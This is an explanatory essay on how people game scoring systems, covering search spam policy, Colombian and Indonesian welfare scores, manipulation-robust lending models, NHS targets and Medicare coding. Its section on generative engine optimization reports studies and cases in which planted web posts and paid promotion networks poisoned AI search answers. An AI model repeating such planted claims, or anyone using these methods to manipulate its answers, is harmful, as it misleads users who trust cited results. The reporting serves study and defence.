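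The third ban was on site reputation abuse, which the search industry calls parasite SEO. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site. A casino guide therefore ranks higher on a respected newspaper's site than on a new site, and the newspaper can charge for the space. This resembles renting out a place on an old credit card, except that it misleads the page's readers as well as the scorer.

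Google gave sites two months to comply, until 5 May 2024. At first the ban did not cover pages that the host site closely supervised, but Google removed that exception in November 2024. According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), moving penalised pages to another part of the same site does not fix the problem, and may bring broader penalties for trying to evade the policy.

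### The European Commission steps in

Google extended enforcement of its site reputation abuse policy to German sites in January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) describes a search for discount codes in which pages that other companies had supplied to many news sites disappeared from the top results. In April a German media company, ActMeraki, complained to the European Commission that the policy was hurting its revenue, according to The Current.

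The Commission opened an inquiry in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to treat businesses fairly. It was concerned that the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", as JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. Google called the inquiry misguided, but in May 2026 it offered to change how it applied the policy.

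In August 2026, Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that, from 30 August, penalties imposed by staff under this policy would no longer affect results for people searching in the EU, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein. There, Google may instead treat the hosted section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The penalties still apply elsewhere, so a page that ranks well in Germany can be missing from results in the United States. The Commission welcomed the change and will keep monitoring it, according to InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026).

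Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, describes the European remedy as withdrawing a subsidy. That seems to fit the problem better than a penalty, because a useful page loses only the advantage it borrowed from its host site. But the remedy is slower, and Google has not said how long the separation takes. FICO had similar trouble with authorized-user accounts. In both cases, the shortcut that spammers or rental firms used also helped people with a legitimate claim to it.

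### Where optimization becomes spam

Search engine optimization (SEO) is anything a site's owner does to rank higher in search results, and much of it is harmless or helpful. A clear title shows readers and search engines what a page is about. A written description of a photograph helps blind readers and lets a search engine index an image it might otherwise miss. A good page without these features may rank lower than it deserves, so adding them makes the ranking more accurate. One estimate is that at least 80% of web pages use some form of SEO, so a definition of spam that included all SEO would cover most of the web.

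Google's rules depend mostly on why somebody made a page, which is hard to observe. Its current policy on hosted pages therefore lists signs such as whether the page matches the design of the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for it and whether copies appear elsewhere. Google says it would probably act against an unsigned article promoting CBD oil (a cannabis extract) on a business publication's site if the article copied a marketplace's text and the site's menus didn't link to it. It would probably leave alone a news site's cooking section in which a named freelancer interviews celebrity chefs, even though the section earns commission on cookware. No single sign is decisive, so publishers of borderline pages can't be sure whether they comply.

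### A year of product searches

Outside researchers rarely measure how much spam gets through. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. The researchers studied 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results, in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They paid particular attention to affiliate links, which pay a website commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. A site with these links has a reason to attract as many shoppers as possible, whether or not anyone there has tested the products.

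For comparison, Bevendorff and colleagues ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a simple research engine that covers a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages. Hardly anyone would optimize a page for ChatNoir, so it works roughly like an audit measure.

| Search engine | Result pages with affiliate links | Spam sites among the most common sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 9% |
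| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole collection had affiliate links, but most web pages aren't about products, so ChatNoir's 18% is the fairer comparison. Even this comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of SEO, because ChatNoir found fewer reviews than the commercial engines, and reviews are where people put affiliate links.

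Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average, with a correlation of −0.99 between position and the number of links. That figure compares 20 averages, each covering a huge number of pages. Averaging removes nearly all the variation between individual pages, so even a modest trend can look almost perfect. Bevendorff and colleagues could not predict a page's position from its affiliate links, and they do not claim that adding links would raise it. A likelier explanation is that sites that earn more from visitors spend more on SEO. Higher-ranked pages also had more repetitive text, though they were longer and easier to read.

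Google changed its ranking formula substantially eleven times during the study. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update. On the pages with the most affiliate links, the number of those links fell sharply after September 2022 but gradually rose again between updates. Some sites began as plausible review pages and later switched to mass-produced lists of Amazon products. Others had probably changed hands or been hijacked, well before Google banned the misuse of old domains in 2024. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that the updates had a noticeable but mostly short-lived effect.

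Many headlines said that Google was getting worse. Google objected, with some justice, that the study had found less affiliate spam in its results at the end than at the beginning. In a chart of the most common sites, Google counted two spam sites at the start and one at the end, Search Engine Roundtable reports. Google also objected that product reviews are a narrow category and don't represent the billions of other searches people make. Bevendorff and colleagues had chosen reviews because they seemed particularly vulnerable, so their figures can't be applied to other kinds of search. The figures are also out of date, because the study ended six months before the bans of March 2024. The finding that spam recovers between updates may be more accurate today than the percentages. Google is still releasing spam updates, and its third of 2026 came in August.

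### Influencing answers written by AI

Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches, and chatbots such as ChatGPT often search the web before they answer. A web page can therefore influence people who never visit it. Marketers call attempts to influence these AI answers generative engine optimization, or GEO. Like SEO, it includes honest work, such as stating facts clearly and giving sources.

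The BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. The false claim was easy to spread because nobody else had written about the subject.

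Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a larger test of the same kind on ten AI search services. They invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and wrote about it on public platforms where anyone can open an account. Eight of the ten services cited the posts within seven days, the fastest after about 24 hours. The researchers had put distinctive names and phrases in the posts to recognise later, and in the strongest case these appeared in 65.7% of a service's subsequent answers.

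The choice of site mattered far more than the number of posts. On one service, 20 websites received 70.8% of all citations. In matched comparisons on obscure topics, one article on a site that a service already cited often had more effect than 20 posts on sites it rarely cited. None of the services cited a self-hosted blog within a week, even after 40 posts. This works like parasite SEO, except that the host is often a public platform that charges nothing and reviews posts within minutes, if at all.

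Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and one AI service cited a post within an hour. A single purchase is weak evidence of how often such firms succeed, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that anyone can reliably change an answer on any subject. Their topics had little or no competition, whereas a firm trying to make an unknown brand of headphones the top recommendation would compete with thousands of existing pages.

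### A paid network in China

The best evidence for products with real competitors comes from *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO firm, noted which accounts published them, and searched for other accounts promoting the same clients. They found 1,985 accounts on three platforms, which had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. Many of the accounts posed as news outlets or experts, although on one platform their median number of followers was nine. Nearly all the promotion of lesser-known clients was for ordinary goods and services, with health products making up 17% and financial services 14%.

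In October 2026 Tang and colleagues asked nine Chinese and American AI assistants the kind of shopping questions that the articles answered. Of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve, 4.5% came from accounts they had identified. The share rose to 20% when they also counted copies on other sites and any page that mentioned the client. Some of the pages mentioning the client must have been genuine coverage, so the true share is probably between the two figures.

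Eight of the assistants named the network's client in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for a leading brand in the same category. That is remarkable for little-known companies, but the comparison doesn't measure how often the assistants would have named them without the campaign. The 52% also covers only 14 clients with long and heavy campaigns, and the questions resembled the articles' titles.

The network had published 1,185 articles naming a client that makes road bikes. Many described the market as having "one king and four queens", with the client as king. When Tang and colleagues asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, to rank road-bike brands, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three attempts. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the phrase in their titles. Wenxin probably got the hierarchy from the network's articles.

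### False identities and foreign propaganda

In September 2026 the FBI accused an Oregon man and an accomplice of defrauding dozens of women of $1.3 million. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports the allegation that manipulated AI Overviews helped convince the women that the Oregon man was a professional football player. Like Germain's hot dogs, a stranger's identity is a tempting target because there may be few other pages about that person.

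Chatbots did much better on subjects that many people had already written about. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested them with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Political answers can still be manipulated, though. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding that around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions are to content posted by ordinary users.

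### How companies and regulators responded

On 15 May 2026 Google updated its spam policies to state that they also cover AI responses in Search. The update came after the BBC published its investigation, but Google said the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. The policies let Google demote or remove pages designed to manipulate its AI answers, but they do not apply to other companies' chatbots, which may continue to cite those pages.

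In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast in China showed that a generative engine optimization (GEO) service could within days get major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind. The internet regulator then began a campaign against misuse of AI and classed malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Its actions have targeted individual firms and articles. Seven months after the broadcast, all nine assistants that Tang and colleagues tested were still citing pages from the network.

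Tang and colleagues doubt that filtering the text of individual pages will be enough, because each article reads like an ordinary product guide. Several accounts with almost no followers kept writing about the same obscure brand on the same days, which revealed the network. A platform can see this pattern more easily than an AI company because it has the full history of every account. Some companies can use both kinds of evidence. Baidu, for example, runs Wenxin and one of the three platforms where the network published.

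## What happens when people learn the scoring rule

A scorer can make gaming harder by keeping the formula secret, as FICO partly does. But secrecy also stops people from checking a decision about them or finding out how to get a better one. Some of the best evidence on what happens when people learn a formula comes from anti-poverty programmes and from an experiment modelled on phone-based lending.

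### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombian officials surveyed families door to door about their housing, utilities, schooling, family and income. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families with 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed records covering about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003.

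The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality chose when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself. At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify. Interviews became more frequent around mayoral elections, especially before the 1997 vote, probably because local politicians hoped to win support by offering them.

Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Starting in 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003. Scores in household surveys that did not affect anyone's benefits showed no such gap.

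Most of the cheating seems to have involved changing the answers. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, they nearly always got the official score, and the jump at 47 remained. According to one municipality's records, about 45,000 people gave interviews on a single day, all with the same supervisor, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same score of 31. An analyst looking only for bunching would have missed them, because 31 is well below the cutoff. By searching for repeated answers, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 suspicious records. Of these, 97% fell below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey.

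The jump was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close, which suggests that politicians were trading low scores for votes. But the release of the formula may not explain the whole jump. Around the same time, people were learning that they needed a low score as well as an interview, so demand for low scores was probably rising as officials learned how to produce them.

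*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that the published version of the study, from 2011, put the manipulation at the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. Not all of this money went to the well-off. In 1993, people with a score of exactly 47 had an average income of about $49 a month, so families slightly above the cutoff were probably poor too.

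### Hiding televisions in Indonesia

Governments usually keep these formulas secret, but households can still see the questions. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues tested whether the questions alone change what people do. In 2015 Indonesia's government interviewed 25 million households to decide who should get benefits. Interviewers asked about flat-screen televisions in randomly chosen provinces and about the number of rooms in the house in the others.

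About six months later, a separate national survey asked everyone about televisions. Households in provinces where the first questionnaire had mentioned televisions were 15% less likely to report owning one. About 11% of Indonesian households owned a flat-screen television, so the difference was fewer than two households in a hundred. Shops sold as many televisions as before, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the drop came from misreporting. The drop had disappeared a year later. Similar questions about rooms, toilets and phone SIM cards had no detectable effect.

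The households that hid their televisions gained nothing, because the government never used the television question in its formula and the later survey had no connection to benefits. Some people apparently didn't know this or didn't believe it, so even a survey with no stakes may be an unreliable audit measure. The government also uses this survey to calculate poverty rates.

### How far people move

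With a cutoff, people either do enough to reach it or do nothing. If every extra point brings a slightly larger loan or payment, nearly everyone has a reason to raise their score a little.

Take a score based on one behaviour, x, such as the number of calls a person makes. The scorer sets the score at α + βx, where β is the weight on the behaviour. The person would naturally choose x₀, and moving away from it costs ½C(x − x₀)², so small changes are cheap and large ones get steadily more expensive. An extra unit of x brings a benefit of β and costs C(x − x₀). The person stops when these are equal, which gives

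x = x₀ + β/C

With several behaviours, β becomes a list of weights and C becomes a matrix describing how hard the behaviours are to change. Behaviour then shifts by C⁻¹β. The matrix can also represent cases in which changing one behaviour makes another easier to change.

If a behaviour's weight in the score, β, is 2 and the difficulty of changing it, C, is 4, a person shifts their behaviour by 2/4 = 0.5 and their score rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1. Subtracting ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 for the effort of changing leaves them 0.5 ahead. If the scorer doubles the weight to 4, behaviour shifts by 1 and the score rises by 4. The increase in the score is β²/C, so heavily weighted behaviours attract disproportionate gaming.

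As in Gamba and Hennessy's model, gaming would do little harm to accuracy if everyone gamed by the same amount. But if the scorer gives a measure a weight of 2, a person whose cost of gaming is 1 would raise that measure by 2 units and gain 4 points. If an otherwise identical person with a higher cost gained only 1 point, their scores would end up 3 points apart.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

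An ordinary statistical model chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(y − α − βx₀)²

where y is the decision the scorer would ideally make about each person. Björkegren and his co-authors proposed a robust estimator that includes people's reactions in the calculation. It minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x₀ + C⁻¹β))²

The first formula gives the rule that best fits old behaviour, while the second gives the rule that will fit best once people have responded to it.

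A lender might want to lend each applicant 2x₀, where x₀ is the applicant's score before any gaming. Multiplying scores by 2 fits the old records perfectly. But half of the applicants find it four times as hard to raise their scores as the other half do, and the lender can't tell which are which. After the lender announces the rule, the first group's loans grow by 1 unit and the second group's by 4. The lender can subtract the average of 2.5 from every loan, but the first group's loans will then be 1.5 too small and the second group's 1.5 too large.

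| Weight on x | Squared error from gaming | Squared error from too low a weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

A lower weight gives people less reason to game the score, but it also gives too little credit for real differences between them. The robust estimator would set the weight at 1.33, where the total error is lowest.

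Many scorers instead wait for people to react and then refit the model. In this example, the data after the first round of gaming would support a weight of 1.28. People would then game less, so the data from the next round would support 1.63. After several more rounds, the weight would settle at about 1.51, the best fit to the behaviour it produces. The scorer would see no reason to change it, even though 1.33 gives a smaller error.

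Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that when people differ in how easily they can game a score, the scorer should give manipulable data less weight than the best-fitting rule does. Suppose the scorer keeps refitting the rule as people respond to it, until the weight stops changing. A slight cut from that weight does almost no direct harm to accuracy, because the rule was already the best fit. But the cut also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative.

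Sticking to the lower weight is hard. In the example, an analyst who looked only at data produced under a weight of 1.33 would recommend raising it to 1.6. Competition adds to the difficulty, because if several banks use the same credit data, a bank that underweights it will lose out to its rivals, even if all the banks would make better decisions if they all underweighted it. Frankel and Kartik suggest that this could justify government intervention.

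If the people who find a behaviour easiest to change are also the ones the scorer wants to select, their gaming helps the scorer identify them. The best weight on that behaviour may then be higher than it would be if the ability to game were only a nuisance.

Refitting may also fail to settle. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a score based on three behaviours, and chose how hard each behaviour was to change so that gaming would be very damaging. With each refit, the weight on the easiest behaviour to change switched between about 3 and about 0. The average squared error was about 4,200 after the first rule and 1,500 after the second, and it never settled. The robust rule had an error of 6.9. Without gaming, its error would have been 7.3, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary rule.

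### A phone app in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues tested the robust estimator on real people in Kenya, where 27% of adults had a digital loan at the time. Digital lenders often base loan sizes on how applicants use their phones, and some people have learned to exploit this. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had spent months using 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions, then taken $30,000 in a day and vanished.

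The researchers recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of how they used their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people instead. Each week the app offered a challenge. In control weeks, people received a fixed amount whatever they did. In other weeks the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A shilling was worth about one American cent.

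The researchers used these simple challenges to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour. The last column of the table gives β/C for a payment of one cent per unit.

| Behaviour in a week | Estimated cost, C | Predicted increase |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
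| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | almost none |

Texts are cheap, and it is easy to ask a friend to send some. Getting more people to text you takes more effort, and an average across calls is hard to change because every call affects it. People in the top tenth for gaming ability found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as those in the bottom tenth.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner or someone intelligent. Some people learned only which type the app rewarded. Others also saw the exact weights and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the two rules for spotting high earners, in shillings, both starting from a base of about 300.

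| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |

High earners sent fewer texts and made more calls, so the ordinary rule penalised texts and rewarded calls. Its penalty should have led a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week, according to the formula, compared with 3 fewer under the robust rule. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls, which were harder to fake.

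### What disclosure cost

Björkegren and colleagues measured how far each payment was from what the person should have received, given their actual income, intelligence or other characteristic. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square) across all challenges.

| | Weights kept secret | Weights disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

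Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Switching from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one would increase error by only 9.3%, or about 8% in the April 2020 version of the study. But disclosing a robust rule that was already in use secretly would increase error by 11%.

When the rules were disclosed, the robust rule's advantage was statistically significant for all the challenges together, but not for income alone. Neither rule identified high earners well, because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The experiment is better evidence about how the two rules compare than about how well either would work for a lender. It also gave people little time to learn from each other and gave firms no chance to start selling advice. With larger sums at stake for several years, disclosure might reduce accuracy more.

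### Should scorers keep their formulas secret?

The officials who learned the formula in Colombia also controlled the answers, which weakens what seems to be the strongest case for secrecy. Giving the formula to auditors would have been much less risky and might have helped catch the officials. Camacho and Conover themselves needed the formula to show that most of the cheating had involved the answers.

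People may also work out a secret formula, as staff at Temple University did with the U.S. News formula and Bloomberg's fraudster did with a lender's. Björkegren and colleagues warn that a rule that depends on secrecy can fail suddenly when somebody discovers how to exploit it. Secrecy also conflicts with laws such as the European Union's data-protection regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

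In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg doubt that scorers who cite the risk of gaming always mean it. They argue that companies and governments making important decisions in effect work for the public but also have interests of their own. A scorer may cite gaming to avoid admitting that a formula is biased or simply bad. One biased formula was Amazon's program for screening CVs, which systematically put women at a disadvantage.

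Cofone and Strandburg would start by looking at a scorer's errors. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects 50 out of 1,000 good borrowers in one neighbourhood and 200 out of 1,000 in another. Publishing those figures wouldn't help anyone raise their score, but it would give a regulator reason to question the lender. If the errors were uneven, the law would presume that the lender should disclose more unless it could justify secrecy. The lender could give different information to applicants, regulators and the public. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that scorers can ordinarily disclose their main design choices and describe the data they used without making gaming easier.

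This is convincing for error rates, although lenders would struggle to calculate them because they rarely learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It is less certain for design choices. In Indonesia, some people hid their televisions after just seeing a question, but the effect was small and temporary.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as gaming. Cofone and Strandburg exclude strategic behaviour that helps someone avoid an unjustified rejection. Under their definition, a reliable borrower who times a card payment to get a loan they deserve isn't gaming. If such behaviour does count, disclosure enables more gaming, but some of that gaming leads to better decisions.

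The Kenyan experiment measured a scorer's loss under nearly complete disclosure, since people saw the exact weights and had a calculator. Publishing only error rates or a general description should cause a smaller loss than the 9% to 23% found there. The experiment did not measure the benefits of disclosure, such as people spotting mistakes or making real improvements, so it can't show whether disclosure is worthwhile.

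### People who don't calculate

The formula for how far people move assumes they know the rule and respond to it sensibly. In Nairobi, people who knew only which type the app was looking for often guessed wrong. Across all the challenges, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the unrewarded direction. When people could see the weights, 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction. Most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the difference between the groups suggests that secrecy confused people.

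Even well-informed people did less damage than expected. The researchers' model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule, but the actual error was $4.64. The model was much more accurate for the disclosed robust rule, predicting $4.02 when the actual error was $4.13.

People also responded less to penalties than to rewards. In one challenge, described in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), people started with 100 shillings and lost 3 for each call they received during working hours. Psychologists have often found that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, which would suggest a stronger response to penalties. But the weak response may have had practical causes, because it's hard to stop other people from calling, and people who send few texts can't cut back much.

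Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, examine what happens when a scorer wrongly assumes that people calculate correctly. The hypothetical lender had a cutoff of 620, and its applicants found it worthwhile to raise their scores by up to 26 points. To approve only people who started at 620 or more, the lender raises the cutoff to 646. If everyone calculates correctly, exactly the right people get loans, although those who start at 620 have to spend $390 to get one.

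If applicants dislike the cost twice as much as the lender assumed, they will add no more than 13 points. The lender will then reject good borrowers who started between 620 and 632, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence. Under-defence is the opposite mistake. If some applicants overestimate what they have to do and add 30 points, the lender will approve people who started as low as 616.

Lv and colleagues tested their approach on simulated behaviour and existing datasets, so they have not shown how common either mistake is. Ebrahimi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that real responses differ from the standard model, because people in their user study misjudged which features mattered most.

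Scorers can't rely on intuition to predict these responses either. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers with doctorates in related fields, to guess how Kenyans would change their phone use if someone paid them to. The difficulty of changing each behavior, as implied by the guesses, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Even so, in simulations, a robust rule based on the guesses predicted income substantially more accurately than the ordinary rule did, and predicted intelligence about as accurately.

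## How fast, how often and how inventively scores are gamed

Past cases may be a better guide than intuition to how soon gaming starts and how common it becomes. Targets for English hospitals and payments to American health insurers add to the evidence from schools, universities, credit and web search.

### Hospital and ambulance targets in England

From 2001 the Department of Health in England published a yearly rating of up to three stars for each trust, a local organisation within the National Health Service. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, a few of which mattered most. Managers of low-rated trusts faced public embarrassment and a higher risk of losing their jobs. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported results with what auditors, inspectors and patients had found.

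Ambulance trusts had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After this became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. The number of emergencies reached should fall fairly steadily from one minute to the next, but some trusts' records showed a spike at eight minutes, followed by a shortage. Inspectors found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

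The definition of a life-threatening emergency was also loose. Some trusts put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in this category, and others more than 50%. Confusion could explain much of that range, but the loose definition also made it easy for trusts to choose which calls counted.

Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. The share who waited longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Patients' own accounts provide a rough audit of the official figures. In 2004–05, 96% of patients were dealt with within the limit according to official figures, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so some of the improvement was probably real.

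Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period when officials measured waiting times. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that is probably an underestimate.

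Trusts also falsified waiting lists for planned treatment. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood concluded that a "significant minority" of organisations gamed their targets, between 7% and 33% in the studies they reviewed.

The targets nonetheless seem to have shortened waits. In March 2003 hardly anyone in England was reported as waiting over a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the English approach worked. Bevan and Hood are more cautious, because nobody had checked the data systematically enough to show how much of the improvement was real.

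### Diagnosis coding in Medicare Advantage

About 55% of eligible Americans on Medicare get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each person, and more if the person's recorded diagnoses suggest they will need expensive care. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022.

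| What the insurer reports | Yearly payment |
|---|---|
| Age and sex only | $6,726 |
| Diabetes without complications | $8,010 |
| Diabetes and vascular disease | $11,630 |

In traditional Medicare, the government mostly pays doctors for the services they provide, so doctors have little reason to record every condition. Private insurers search old medical records for missed diagnoses and arrange health assessments that turn up more. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation, cites a MedPAC finding that these two methods produce about half of the extra coding.

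In *Upcoding* (2020), Geruso and Layton found that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. They estimated this from changes in counties' average risk scores as more residents joined private plans. If 200 of a county's 1,000 residents switch, and their new insurers record 10% more illness, the county's average score rises by 2% even though nobody's health has changed.

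Recording the extra diagnoses can be gaming even though many of them are true. The score is supposed to predict what a person will cost, but Medicare sets the price of each diagnosis using traditional Medicare's less complete records. An insurer with fuller records therefore gets more money for a patient who is no more expensive to treat.

Some of the extra diagnoses may not even be accurate. MedPAC cites a study that compared the two groups using laboratory results and medical records and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans, although diabetes was. Yet in the data that determine payments, another study found obesity recorded 96% more often among private enrollees and one stage of kidney disease 56% more often.

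MedPAC projects that extra coding will raise private plans' risk scores by about 10% in 2026. A standard deduction removes part of this, leaving an overpayment of about $22 billion out of $615 billion. (MedPAC puts the total overpayment at $76 billion, but most of that comes from private plans attracting people who cost less than their scores predict.)

The insurance industry disputes these figures. In *MedPAC*, a memo for an industry group, Buck (2026) cites an estimate of only 1.5% to 2% extra coding, from an analysis by leaders of the federal agency that runs Medicare. MedPAC assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid status and living situation are equally ill on average, so its estimate would be too high if private plans attracted sicker people. However, several recent studies using other methods found slightly more extra coding than MedPAC did. One followed people who had switched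 from traditional Medicare and estimated 18.6% for 2021. These results make an estimate as low as 2% hard to believe, at least for the years the studies covered.

### Three kinds of lag

An adaptation lag is the time people take to respond to a new rule or a fix. The discovery lag runs from when a way of gaming becomes available (the opening) to the first documented gaming. The spread lag runs from the opening to widespread use, when the gaming is common enough to show up across a whole city, country or market. The substitution lag runs from a fix to the first documented use of a replacement method. The dates in the table show when people gamed the score, often years before anyone published the evidence.

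| Case | Discovery lag | Spread lag | Substitution lag | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia's poverty score | 1997–98, about 1 year | The same | Unknown | Strong, from records of 18 million people |
| English ambulance target | 2002–03, about 1 year | The same | Unknown | Good, but the practice may have started earlier |
| Kentucky's state test | 1992–94, at most 2 years | The same | Unknown | Moderate, from a comparison of two tests |
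| Disability exemptions in Florida | 1996–98, about 2 years | The same | Unknown | Moderate, because the rise began before the test |
| England's computing course | 2013–15, about 2 years | 2013–16, under 3 years | 2017, under 1 year | Good, from national entry figures |
| Paid links in web search | 1998–2002, at most 4 years | Unknown | Months, in 2022–23 | Weak for discovery, good for later updates |
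| Medicare diagnosis coding | 2004–08, at most 4 years | The same | 2016–18, about 2 years | Good on size, disputed on cause |
| Rented credit histories | 1975–2007, 32 years | Unknown | None documented | Good on when firms appeared, with no count of customers |
| Mathematics test in an unnamed district | Unknown | Unknown | 1987–90, at most 3 years | Moderate, from one district |
| New York exam marks | Before 2004 | Before 2004 | None found by 2013 | Strong, from 1.6 million exams |
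| Law school entrance scores | Unknown | Unknown | 2009, already in use | Weak, mostly from interviews |

Most discovery lags with known dates are between one and four years. The lag was about two years for England's computing course, which is fairly typical, and 32 years for rented credit histories.

The short lags are less precise than they look. Kentucky's teachers may have adapted within months, but the national test that exposed the score inflation ran only every few years. The discovery and spread lags are often the same because researchers detected the gaming in data for a whole population and could not have seen a few early cases in a single town.

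The 32-year lag for rented credit histories is counted from 1975, the date of the rule that made renting possible. A good score became much more valuable once mortgage lenders started relying on scores in the 1990s, and counting from 1995 gives a lag of about 12 years. Families had also been sharing credit histories for free long before any firm sold them. Avery and colleagues found that by 2003, over a third of people with enough credit history to score had at least one account as an authorized user. The 32 years therefore measure how long a market took to appear, and nobody knows when the first person joined a relative's account just to improve their score.

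The ambulance target has the same problem in reverse. Its discovery lag is about one year if counted from when the star ratings gave the target serious consequences, but seven years if counted from when the target began.

### Stakes, ease and intermediaries

Fast gaming probably requires some stakes, since the ambulance figures changed abruptly after the target began to affect managers' careers. But larger stakes don't reliably make gaming faster. Chicago teachers responded within about a year to the threat of sanctions, though no elementary school had yet been sanctioned. A better credit score could save a borrower thousands of dollars on a mortgage, yet renting a place on a stranger's credit card account took decades to become a business.

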